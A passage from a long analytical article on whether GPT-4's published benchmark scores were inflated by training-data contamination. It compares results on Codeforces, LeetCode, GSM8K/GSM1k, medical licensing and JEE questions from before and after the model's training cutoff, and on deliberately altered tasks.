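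The commenter with the most popular reply in that part of the discussion took the low score as a sign that contests teach a deeper kind of thinking than exams test. The commenter added that this kind of thinking is rarer, so the internet has less material from which to learn it. This explanation fits GPT-4's failures on recent problems but does not account for its successes on old ones. A sceptic in the same discussion proposed a better way to test whether a model could do more than copy, by giving it a non-trivial problem with no publicly available solution.

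### Why the official rating was not inflated

OpenAI searched the training data and found no matches for its Codeforces problems, which also came from recent contests. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in AI Snake Oil, Horace He's test therefore did not show that OpenAI's published Codeforces score was inflated.

The ten failures were close to what GPT-4's official rating of 392 predicts. Codeforces sets a problem's difficulty so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 392 should solve about 9% of problems rated 800 and fail ten in a row about 40% of the time. The ten successes are much harder to reconcile with the rating. Even a contestant rated 784, GPT-4's approximate average in the simulations where it solved something, would solve ten such problems in a row less than once in a thousand tries. These figures are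 rough, because they assume that all the problems were rated 800 and that a single average describes GPT-4's ability.

The choice of contests greatly affected GPT-4's published rating. If OpenAI had used contests from before 2021, GPT-4 would probably have solved at least one easy problem in nearly all of them. With few zeros in the average, its rating might have been twice as high, and readers could not have told from the number alone that the increase came from memorization.

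OpenAI staff do not appear to have replied publicly to Horace He's finding. OpenAI released its technical report on the same day as GPT-4, so the report's conclusion that contamination had little effect was not a response to him. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's was about the tests in its report and Horace He used other problems.

### Scores without a date to split them by

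The Codeforces result mattered mainly because of what it suggested about other tests. GPT-4 looked like a competent beginner on old problems, and anyone who tried only those would have had no reason to doubt it. The failures appeared only on problems from after the training cutoff. For most of the tests in OpenAI's report, nobody had compared results on old and new problems.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination in the non-coding tests, because they knew of no clean way to separate the questions by date. They thought the only sure ways to avoid it were to write a new exam for each model or to keep the questions private. They made an exception for the bar exam because Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre had helped with it, which they took to imply a new exam, though there is no mention of one in the report.

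They were probably too pessimistic about the other exams. OpenAI used 2022 papers for the American chemistry olympiad, two American school mathematics contests and the written parts of the AP exams. Organisers publish a new paper for each of these every year, so anyone could have compared GPT-4's marks on papers from, say, 2019 and 2022. The results would have been harder to interpret than those from Codeforces, because a yearly exam has fewer questions, the papers vary in difficulty, and exam boards reuse the same kinds of question. The comparison would still have been more informative than a score on one year's paper.

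The other coding tests were the most likely to have the same problem as Codeforces. HumanEval predated GPT-4's cutoff, and OpenAI had flagged a quarter of its problems. The Leetcode scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI found no matches for the 166 Leetcode problems it used, but gave no dates for them. GPT-4 solved 31 of the 41 easy ones, a much better result than on recent Codeforces problems. Those problems may have been old ones that the search missed, or they may have been easier than the Codeforces ones, since many Leetcode exercises are variations on standard interview questions, while Codeforces contests are supposed to contain new ideas.

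The result does not carry over directly to exams in law or medicine. A Codeforces problem often depends on one trick, so remembering it can make the difference between having most of the answer and having none. A new question about contract law usually tests the same rules as hundreds of older ones, so a model that has learned those rules can answer it without having seen it before. The gap in scores between old and new questions should therefore be smaller on these exams, even if the model has memorised many of the old questions.

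For tests without usable dates, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested looking for other signs of memorisation, such as sensitivity to wording. They cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had changed details of a business-school exam question in ways that would not fool a person. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got the changed question wrong. But a reader who tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 commented under the article that it answered correctly every time.

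## Larger studies of problems published before and after the cutoff

Horace He's twenty problems made luck an unlikely explanation, but they were too few to measure how far GPT-4's results fell or to test other causes. In late 2023, two research teams made the same comparison with far more problems.

### Eight thousand Codeforces problems

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to June 2023 and tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on them. They treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to divide things into comparable groups. The 2023 paper covers 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. The conference version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), covers 45 fewer problems from before the cutoff and reports slightly different results.

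GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem, and the researchers ran it on the problem's test cases. Their pass rate is the share of test cases the program passed, so a program that Codeforces would reject can still get partial credit. One of the later problems, "Garland", has the lowest difficulty rating, 800. The task is to switch on four coloured bulbs without operating the same colour twice in a row, which is impossible only if all four have the same colour. GPT-4's program reported that it was impossible unless all four colours were different, yet it passed 46.7% of the test cases.

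On this measure, GPT-4's pass rate was 37% for the earlier problems and 16% for the later ones. GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%.

Such a fall could have many causes, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a pattern that memorisation would produce. They counted how often each Codeforces problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, including many solutions to Codeforces problems. If GPT-4 had memorised solutions from the web, it should have done better on problems with many copies there, but only if those copies existed before its cutoff. A problem from 2022 could have had just as many copies by July 2023, when the researchers counted, but they would have appeared too late to help GPT-4.

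They reported the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Here, an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double each time the number of GitHub mentions grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale the regression uses. A ratio of 1 means that the odds stay the same. The regression compares problems of equal difficulty. The table shows the odds ratios with their 95% confidence intervals. Code Bison is a Google programming model whose cutoff the researchers assumed to be February 2023.

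| Model | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038–1.050) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.023 (1.017–1.030) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Code Bison | 1.033 (1.027–1.040) | 1.023 (0.978–1.071) |

The first version of the paper gives a ratio of 1.045 for GPT-4 before the cutoff and the same 1.000 after it. In their conference talk, Roberts and colleagues said that to conclude a model was contaminated, they required GitHub mentions to be associated with success before the cutoff but not after it. Ideally, the difference between the two ratios would also be statistically significant. On Codeforces, only GPT-4 met all of these criteria.

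The connection between GitHub mentions and success disappears for problems from 2022. This rules out the possibility that the connection arises only because problems that are easier than their ratings suggest become more popular. That would produce a connection even for a model that remembered nothing, but it should do so equally for the 2022 problems.

The effect is small, however. A thousand times as many mentions would raise GPT-4's pass rate on an earlier problem from 37% to about 44%. Raising it from 16% to 37% this way would take hundreds of billions of times as many mentions. GitHub popularity therefore explains very little of the fall from 37% to 16%, even if memory explains most of it. GPT-4 may need only a few copies of a solution to learn it, so further copies would add little. The count is also a crude measure of GPT-4's training data, since it covers problem names and numbers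 instead of solutions and includes pages written after the cutoff.

The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. The regression treats every test case as a separate trial, but a program with a bug tends to fail many tests at once, and some problems have over 500 tests. The researchers do not report correcting for this. If they did not, the true intervals for GPT-4 are wider and might overlap.

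### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles, each with a single answer, usually a number, that people normally find by writing a program. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the answer rather than a program. It got some of the 765 puzzles published before the cutoff right and none of the 72 published after it. Among the earlier puzzles, GPT-4 was more likely to be right about those mentioned more often on GitHub. The odds ratio was 1.476, a much stronger effect than on Codeforces, though with a wide interval of 1.127 to 1.947.

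GPT-4's success on any Project Euler problems is more surprising than its failure on the later ones. A model that gives the answer to a long calculation without working it out was most likely trained on the answer. Roberts and colleagues argued this in their talk and said the successes alone made them fairly sure of memorisation. The argument is weaker for the simplest puzzles, such as the site's first, which asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000 and can be solved with a short formula.

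Chris Cundy, a machine-learning researcher, had reached the same conclusion earlier in 2023 in a blog post titled "GPT-4 memorizes Project Euler numerical solutions". Roberts and colleagues name his work and Horace He's as the informal analyses they built on.

### The fall at each level of difficulty

*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, December 2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and reported its success rate by difficulty. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor.

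| Difficulty | Problems solved, before the cutoff | Problems solved, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| Medium | 43.7% | 0% |
| Hard | 11.4% | 0% |

The fall is much steeper than the one Roberts and colleagues measured, mainly because a program gets no credit here for passing only some of the tests.

If GPT-4 solves 81.4% of old easy problems, the chance that it solves ten out of ten, as it did in Horace He's test, is 0.814¹⁰, or about 13%. If it solves 11.7% of new ones, the chance that it fails ten in a row, as it also did, is 0.883¹⁰, or about 29%. The chance of both is a little under 4%. A more typical outcome would have been eight old problems solved and one new one, so his result overstated the gap somewhat, but the gap was real. The calculation is approximate because he used an earlier version of GPT-4 and a different mix of problems. He described his problems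 as the easiest on the site, and GPT-4 may do better on those than on the average easy problem.

The results on new problems also agree with OpenAI's. The 11.7% that Huang and colleagues found is close to the 9% that GPT-4's official rating predicts for problems rated 800. For problems rated 1200, that rating predicts less than 1%. The results on old problems suggest a much higher rating, since someone who solves 81.4% of problems rated 800 should be rated about 1050.

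### Did the problems become harder?

The simplest alternative explanation to memorisation is that Codeforces contests contained more hard problems after September 2021. GPT-4 would then have done worse on the later contests even if it had memorised nothing.

Roberts and colleagues tested this by sorting the problems into four bands of difficulty and comparing the share in each band before and after the cutoff. They found no significant difference, but they appear to have made a mistake. They say they ran a chi-squared test on normalised counts, which normally means shares that add up to 1. A statistic calculated from shares ignores the number of problems. Their value was 0.073. Multiplied by the 1,378 later problems, it becomes about 100, and anything above 7.8 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the mix of difficulties probably did change. They were more cautious in their talk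 than in the paper. They accepted that Codeforces problems had shifted in many ways that were hard to separate, but argued that the effect on GPT-4 was large enough for their conclusion to stand.

The mistake has a limited effect because their main regression controls for difficulty, and Huang and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty.

Both studies still depend on a rating representing the same difficulty over time. Codeforces bases a problem's rating on how contestants did, so if contestants were stronger in 2022 than in 2015, a problem rated 800 in 2022 would be harder than an old one with the same rating. Neither study can rule out such drift from the ratings alone. But GPT-4 solved 11.7% of the new easy problems and 11.4% of the old hard ones. For drift to be the whole explanation, the new easy problems would have to be about as hard as the old hard ones, a change large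 enough that beginners would have noticed.

### Changes in wording and test data

New problems might also have longer or more confusing descriptions. Huang and colleagues tried simplifying the descriptions, giving a model further training, and asking it to reason step by step. None of these reliably improved the results, which suggests awkward wording was not the main obstacle.

There is better evidence that the test data changed. Codeforces prints a few simple test cases with each problem, and Roberts and colleagues found that the median length of the input in these cases rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. One likely reason is that newer problems more often combine several small cases into one test, which a program passes only if it gets all of them right. A faulty program would then earn less partial credit than on an older problem.

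The researchers also tried to collect the tests that Codeforces hides during a contest and shows afterwards, but they discarded any that the site had abridged because of their length. As a result, they had no hidden tests for 41% of the later problems, compared with 8% of the earlier ones. They therefore checked GPT-4's solutions to many of the later problems against a different and much smaller set of tests. This difference probably does not explain the GitHub pattern, which was similar when the researchers used only the printed tests or only the hidden ones, but it may explain some of the fall from 37% to 16%. The results of Huang and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem, because packing cases together does not affect whether a program solves the whole problem.

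### Results from other models

Memorization should affect each model according to its training data, so comparing models could help distinguish it from a change in Codeforces, which should affect them all. Roberts and colleagues could make little use of this comparison. They also tested two weaker models, text-davinci-002 and Code Llama, but both had pass rates below 1% on Codeforces, too low to compare. Code Bison had a later cutoff, but only 217 of the problems in the study were published after that date, too few for a clear result.

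Huang and colleagues had more success with DeepSeek-Coder, an open programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On easy problems published after September 2021, its scores fell far less than GPT-4's did. If the later problems had been much harder, DeepSeek-Coder's scores should have dropped sharply too. The comparison is imperfect because a model that starts with a lower score has less room to fall. DeepSeek-Coder may also have trained on some of the later problems, but that would support the case for memorization, since it would mean that having seen the problems kept its scores up.

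They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 with a cutoff of April 2023. It did better than the original on problems published between September 2021 and April 2023, which only the newer model could have seen in large numbers. Memorization could explain this, but so could a general improvement in programming ability. The result is evidence of memorization only to the extent that GPT-4 Turbo's advantage is larger on these problems than on problems from other dates.

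### A sudden fall or a slow decline

Most of the rival explanations involve gradual change. Contestants improve over years, and problem-setters slowly change their habits. A problem from 2012 has also had much longer than one from 2020 to attract blog posts and copied solutions. This last explanation is itself a kind of contamination, but it too would make GPT-4's results decline steadily with newer problems, without an abrupt change in September 2021.

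A sharp drop in GPT-4's pass rate in September 2021 would therefore be much stronger evidence of memory than a slow decline, but two averages cannot distinguish between them. The problems Roberts and colleagues used date from 2010 to 2023, and the midpoints of the periods before and after the cutoff are between six and seven years apart. If the pass rate had declined by about three percentage points with each year of publication, the averages would have been about 37% and 16% even without a break at the cutoff. Their stronger evidence for a break is indirect and comes from the GitHub pattern, which holds before the cutoff but not after it.

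Huang and colleagues described a cliff-like decline in results after September 2021, across all levels of difficulty and types of problem. This agrees with the narrower test by Narayanan and Kapoor, who located the change to within about a week. The kinds of error in GPT-4's programs were already shifting slowly on problems from before the cutoff, so either the problems or GPT-4's familiarity with them must have been changing. This gradual change may account for part of the difference between old and new problems, but not for the sudden decline.

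Training data from after the cutoff cannot explain the fall either. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was trained on a small amount of it, but any Codeforces solutions it contained would have helped GPT-4 with newer problems and made the fall smaller. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen more of this data than GPT-4, because GPT-3.5's success on problems published after the cutoff still had a weak, statistically uncertain association with how often they were mentioned on GitHub.

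### Copying or practice

The two studies make it very likely that GPT-4 did better on old Codeforces problems because of what was in its training data, but they cannot establish that it copied the solutions.

A program can be correct because the model reproduces one it has seen, because it recalls the main trick and writes the rest, or because it has learned a method from similar problems. All three become harder after the cutoff. For an old problem, GPT-4 could have trained on both the earlier problems that inspired it and the later ones that borrowed from it. For a problem from 2022, only the earlier ones were available. GPT-4 could therefore do worse on new problems even if a filter had removed every exact copy of the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained small models on rewritten puzzles from half of a benchmark and found that they also improved on the other half, which shows that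 practice on similar problems can help.

Memorisation alone does not explain some of the results well. GPT-4 still did better on easier problems among those published after its cutoff. In the regression by Roberts and colleagues, doubling a problem's difficulty rating cut the odds of passing a test by 82% for problems published before the cutoff and by 67% for those published after it. A model that had only memorised solutions would have failed new problems of every difficulty about equally. GPT-4 had some ability to program, though not enough to solve many new contest problems. Other researchers found that it solved many LeetCode problems published after its cutoff, so its Codeforces results are a poor guide to how it does on simpler programming tasks.

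The researchers also tested GPT-4's memory more directly by giving it a problem's number and asking for the title. Judging from their published figures, GPT-4 produced about 29% of the title words for earlier problems and 26% for later ones, and the number of GitHub mentions made no significant difference. It may have been guessing common words. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that GPT-4 could link a title to its contest, though this may be easier than recalling a title from a number. A model can also remember how to solve a problem without remembering its title.

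Whether GPT-4 memorised the answers or learned to solve familiar types of problem matters little for predicting how it will do in the next contest. It does matter for judging how the model works, because a model that does well on familiar types of problem has learned something beyond the answers themselves, even if it does badly on new types.

### Date-split comparisons after 2023

Roberts and colleagues urged researchers to release benchmarks in stages rather than all at once, so that some questions would always be newer than the latest model. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps adding problems from LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and records when each one appeared. Users can then score a model on only the problems published after its cutoff.

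This makes the date-split comparison a routine way of testing models, but each later cutoff adds to the problems a model may have trained on. A recent cutoff leaves few problems for a fair test, as happened with Code Bison. Similar scores before and after the cutoff also do not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. If the new questions closely resemble the old ones, training on the old ones will raise the scores on both.

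In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the same 721 LeetCode problems in different programming languages. The problems dated from 2021 to 2025 and were divided into six periods. The share GPT-4o solved fell from 52.0% to 32.8% in Java, one of the most widely used languages, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. There was no such fall in the less common languages OCaml and Haskell.

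The researchers do not report adjusting for difficulty, so the Java result alone could mean that LeetCode's problems had become harder. But the problems were the same in every language, and harder ones should have lowered the OCaml and Haskell scores too. The OCaml score was high enough for a drop to show, since GPT-4o solved 36.2% of all the problems in OCaml, almost as many as the 38.8% it solved in Scala. About a fifth of its OCaml and Haskell programs did not compile, so they could not run. This would have hidden part of any drop, though probably not all of it.

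Lang and colleagues interpret the fall as a possible sign of contamination and attribute the flat results to the small amount of OCaml and Haskell code in models' training data. Scala does not fit this explanation neatly, because it is also much less common than Java. But programmers can write Scala in much the same style as Java, and the researchers found step-by-step constructions typical of languages like Java in 88% of GPT-4o's Scala programs, compared with 42% of its OCaml programs. GPT-4o may have adapted memorized Java solutions to Scala, which would take less rewriting than adapting them to OCaml.

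## Evidence that GPT-4 could solve questions it had not seen

GPT-4 solved few Codeforces problems from after its training cutoff. But when researchers tested it on new programming exercises and new school mathematics problems, it scored about as well as OpenAI's published results would suggest. If its other scores had depended on memory as much as its Codeforces scores did, it should have failed these new questions too.

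### New problems on LeetCode

Bubeck and colleagues (2023), a group at Microsoft with early access to GPT-4, ran the best-known of these tests in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. After finding that the model could pass mock job interviews made up of LeetCode problems, they tried it on 100 problems that LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after the cutoff. GPT-4 wrote a Python function for each problem, and LeetCode's own checker tested whether it was correct.

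To compare GPT-4 with people, they calculated the average share of LeetCode contest entrants who solved the problems. The table shows their figures beside those OpenAI reported for its own 166 LeetCode problems.

| Difficulty | GPT-4 on new problems, first attempt | GPT-4 on new problems, best of five attempts | Human contest entrants | GPT-4 on OpenAI's problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2% | 86.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% (31 of 41) |
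| Medium | 40.0% | 60.0% | 37.7% | 26.3% (21 of 80) |
| Hard | 10.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% (3 of 45) |
| All | 38.0% | 53.0% | 38.2% | 33.1% (55 of 166) |

On its first attempt, GPT-4 did about as well as the average entrant, but the comparison is rough. Entrants have 90 minutes for four problems, so many run out of time before they reach the hardest one, which makes GPT-4 look better. However, they can also correct and resubmit a failed program, while GPT-4's first-attempt score counts only one try.

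The last column also helps test whether GPT-4 had memorised LeetCode solutions. OpenAI did not date its LeetCode problems, and many may have been old. If GPT-4 had memorised solutions to old LeetCode problems as thoroughly as it seems to have memorised Codeforces ones, it should have done much better on OpenAI's set than on the new problems. At the success rates Bubeck and colleagues found on the new problems, it would have solved about 65 of OpenAI's 166. It solved 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If OpenAI's problems were also recent, the comparison can't be used to test for memorisation, but it still shows that OpenAI's LeetCode scores were a fair guide to how GPT-4 would do on new LeetCode problems.

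### Why GPT-4 did better on LeetCode than on Codeforces

Readers of the Microsoft paper soon objected that new LeetCode problems are often old interview questions. Companies reuse their questions for years, candidates describe them on forums, and LeetCode turns some of them into problems. A problem that LeetCode posted in November 2022 could therefore have been on the web, with answers, before September 2021. The posting date shows only that LeetCode's version was not in GPT-4's training data. Bubeck and colleagues did not rule out earlier versions, which would be hard to do without searching that data.

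Recycling probably explains part of GPT-4's success, but a simpler explanation is that many LeetCode problems don't require a new idea. The task in "Convert the Temperature", an easy problem from November 2022, is to write a function that converts Celsius to Kelvin and Fahrenheit, and the problem text includes both formulas. A model that can write Python will solve this problem even if it has not seen it before. The program for "Garland", the Codeforces problem about coloured bulbs that GPT-4 got wrong, is also short, but the programmer first has to work out a rule that isn't stated in the problem.

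GPT-4's good results on LeetCode are therefore consistent with its bad results on Codeforces. It could turn a clear description, even one it had not seen before, into working code, but it was much worse at finding the trick that a contest problem depends on. With an old Codeforces problem, it could recall the trick. The LeetCode result is good evidence that GPT-4 could write code from a clear description, but weak evidence of how it handles a really unfamiliar problem.

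### New questions written to match an old test

Dates are only a rough guide to what a model has seen, so it is more reliable to write new questions and keep them private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM8K is the benchmark of primary-school word problems on which OpenAI had reported a score of 92.0% for GPT-4. The researchers called their new test GSM1k.

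Scale AI paid people in the United States to write the questions without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a different problem that took that many steps. Other workers solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the question if the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 questions, 1,375 passed this check and a further review. The researchers then dropped some more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models, which left 1,205 questions. The project cost about $180,000.

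The method depends on the two tests being equally hard, so the researchers compared their difficulty. They showed people five questions, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and offered a reward for picking the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also had 14 people answer questions for 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. Finally, the researchers tried two models whose training data was older than GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This check is weak, since the larger version of GPT-2 got less than 1% of either test right.

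They then gave both tests to several dozen models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |

The drops in the first three rows are too large to be chance, so the test can detect inflated scores. GPT-4's score did not drop, and it also rose slightly when the researchers repeated the test with a different prompt. However, the smaller changes depended heavily on the prompt. With the second prompt, the drop for Yi-6B-Chat shrank to 5.8 points, and one mathematical model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 6.4.

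How much memorisation could the result for GPT-4 still hide? Suppose that a model gets a share *g* of new questions right, and that it remembers the answers to a share *m* of the old ones. If it always gets the remembered ones right and does as well on the others as on new questions, its score on the old test will be

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*.

If GPT-4 remembered a share *m* of the test questions and could solve a share *g* without memory, memory would add *m* × (1 − *g*) to its score. GPT-4 got 92.3% of the new questions right, so memory could add less than eight points. If it had remembered a quarter of GSM8K, it should have scored about 94%, noticeably above the 91.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured. If it had remembered a tenth, the gain would have been less than one point, which a test of this size cannot reliably detect. Slightly more memorisation would be possible if the new questions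 were easier than those in GSM8K. The result therefore rules out large-scale memorisation of GSM8K but is consistent with OpenAI's finding that 1% or so of the test questions were in GPT-4's training data.

Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for why the strongest models showed no drop. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have trained on the test, or their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data. The researchers leaned towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model to show no drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had taken this care with only its largest model. Their results for the Llemma models also support this explanation, since the public training data for these models included a few GSM8K questions, yet their scores did not drop.

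GSM1k also has limits as evidence about the original dispute. Zhang and colleagues queried the models between April and July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, and did not state which version of GPT-4 they used. GSM1k's question writers also deliberately imitated GSM8K, whose training questions OpenAI had included in GPT-4's training. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could solve new questions of the kind it had been trained on, but it might have done less well on school mathematics in an unfamiliar style.

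### Medical questions behind a paywall, and a new entrance exam

Most professional exams have no equivalent of GSM1k. The nearest substitute in medicine is *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), which appeared within days of GPT-4's release. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and one at OpenAI. They bought 2,173 practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination from the board that helps to run it. Because the board sells these questions, a program that collects public web pages should not find them. The researchers also used 376 official sample questions that anyone can download.

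GPT-4 answered 86.65% of the purchased questions and 86.70% of the free ones correctly when the prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, it scored 83.76% and 84.31%. Candidates need roughly 60% to pass. GPT-3.5 scored between 49% and 59% on the same material. Nori and colleagues concluded that the official questions were unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data, partly because of the paywall and partly because they could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

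The near-identical scores may not be a clean comparison between exposed and protected questions. The free files appear to date from October 2021, just after GPT-4's cutoff, so the model may have seen few of those questions either, unless they had been in earlier editions. The score on the purchased questions is better evidence than the comparison. Students can still copy paywalled questions onto forums, and Heaven (2023) pointed out in *Large language models aren't people* that GPT-4 could still have seen similar questions. However, leaks would have had to be very extensive to matter here. By the formula above, if GPT-4 could answer only 60% of new questions, it would need to have memorised about two-thirds of the purchased ones to score 86.65%.

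It is debatable whether learning from similar questions, rather than identical ones, counts against GPT-4. An examiner who asks which drug most likely caused a patient's shortness of breath is testing whether the candidate knows the drug's side effects, and it matters little whether the candidate learned them from a textbook or from another exam.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) compared GPT-4's results by date on a much harder exam, JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. Candidates sat the 2023 exam in June, after GPT-4's release. The researchers had the model reason through each question step by step several times and took its most common answer. It scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 2023 questions and 0.396 on those from earlier years. The researchers considered this a small difference and noted that some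 of the earlier exams, such as 2017's, were easier. Because GPT-4's scores were low, memorised answers could have raised them considerably, so this is a stronger test for memorisation than an exam on which it gets nearly everything right.

### Familiar questions with a change

A researcher can change a familiar question so that a remembered answer no longer fits, instead of writing a new test. Melanie Mitchell's reworded business-school question is an early example, but she found that GPT-3.5 failed it, and one question would be very little evidence about GPT-4, whether it answered correctly or not.

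Mitchell also altered a puzzle from the Microsoft paper, and this time GPT-4 failed. Bubeck and colleagues had asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it had sensibly suggested arranging the eggs on the book and resting the laptop on them. According to Heaven, Mitchell asked it to stack a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested standing the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. This failure shows that one good answer is weak evidence that GPT-4 understands physical objects. But Mitchell's puzzle may simply be harder, and without several versions of each puzzle, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4 failed because the puzzle was difficult or because it was unfamiliar.

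In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) systematically altered 11 tasks that language models do well, changing one rule in each but keeping the method of solution the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 rather than 83. Anyone who understands carrying can do the sum in either base. Another task used the Python exercises in HumanEval but told the model to write in an imaginary language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a third, the researchers swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game and asked whether a four-move opening was legal, which a player could not work out just by remembering the standard openings.

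A model might fail such a task simply because it ignored the changed rule. To check for this, the researchers added easy control questions. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model applying the rule should answer that 20 comes after 18.

GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that language models have some general skill at these tasks but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

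This is a different kind of dependence on training data from the one Horace He found on Codeforces. Even if the training data had contained none of the addition problems, GPT-4 would still have had far more practice in base 10, so removing test questions from the data would not change the result. People who rarely use base 9 would also make more mistakes in it, at least at first, so the drop does not prove that GPT-4 lacks general skill. It does mean that a high score on HumanEval measures skill at ordinary Python exercises, and that the same model may do much worse on a project that departs from the usual conventions.

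### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied directly to their critics in another dispute over altered questions. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they tested GPT-3 on analogy problems and found that it often matched or beat people. Early tests of GPT-4 gave even better results. To avoid contamination, they had invented some of the problems, including a set of number grids based on the picture puzzles in IQ tests. Taylor Webb was himself sceptical of GPT-4's exam scores. He told Heaven that many published tests were almost certainly in the training data, "so I think we really can't conclude much of anything".

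The critics concentrated on problems with strings of letters. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and later Martha Lewis and Mitchell, replaced the normal alphabet with a shuffled one. Hodel and West's begins x y l k w b f z t. If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", what does "k w b f" become? In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the last letter should move two places, from f to t, giving "k w b t". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the normal one. The critics argued that the models' earlier success had depended on familiar material.

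Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed another explanation. These problems require counting places in a list, and language models are bad at counting. They gave the same kinds of problem to 196 people and to a newer GPT-4 model, which they tested with and without the ability to write and run small programs. GPT-4 did about as well as the people when it could run programs and clearly worse when it could not. It used the programs to look up the letters' positions and worked out the rules itself.

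Human performance was not very high. The published error counts imply that GPT-4 with programs solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%. Many of its mistakes came from using a simpler rule that also fitted the example, as people's mistakes often did.

Webb and colleagues also had to deal with possible contamination in their own test, because this version of GPT-4 had a training cutoff of December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems. They made up a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with programs did equally well on it. They also tried an older version with a cutoff of April 2023, which did about as badly without programs as the newer one. Memory of the published problems therefore does not explain the results.

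Their counting explanation is plausible but not fully established, because they told GPT-4 without programs to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with programs was free to reason at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. The best support for the counting explanation comes from one group of ten problems, in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It used a program to measure the gap in only one of the ten, and that was the only one it got right.

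The exchange shows why a drop in performance on altered questions is hard to interpret. The critics had changed both the familiarity of the alphabet and the amount of counting, and the counting alone could have caused a drop even in a model that had memorised nothing.

### How much memory could add to each score

The formula from the GSM8K comparison can also be used to compare tests. It gives the share of old questions GPT-4 would have to remember to explain the gap between its scores on old and new questions, if memory were the only cause.

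| Test | Score on old questions | Score on new questions | Share of old questions remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, easy problems | 81.4% | 11.7% | about 79% |
| JEE Advanced | 39.6% | 33.8% | about 9% |
| GSM8K and GSM1k | 91.1% | 92.3% | none detectable |

The last column is an upper estimate in the first two rows, because harder new questions or practice on similar old ones would also widen the gap. The contrast is still too large to dismiss. If GPT-4 had memorized GSM8K as thoroughly as it apparently memorized easy Codeforces problems, it would have scored about 98% on GSM8K.

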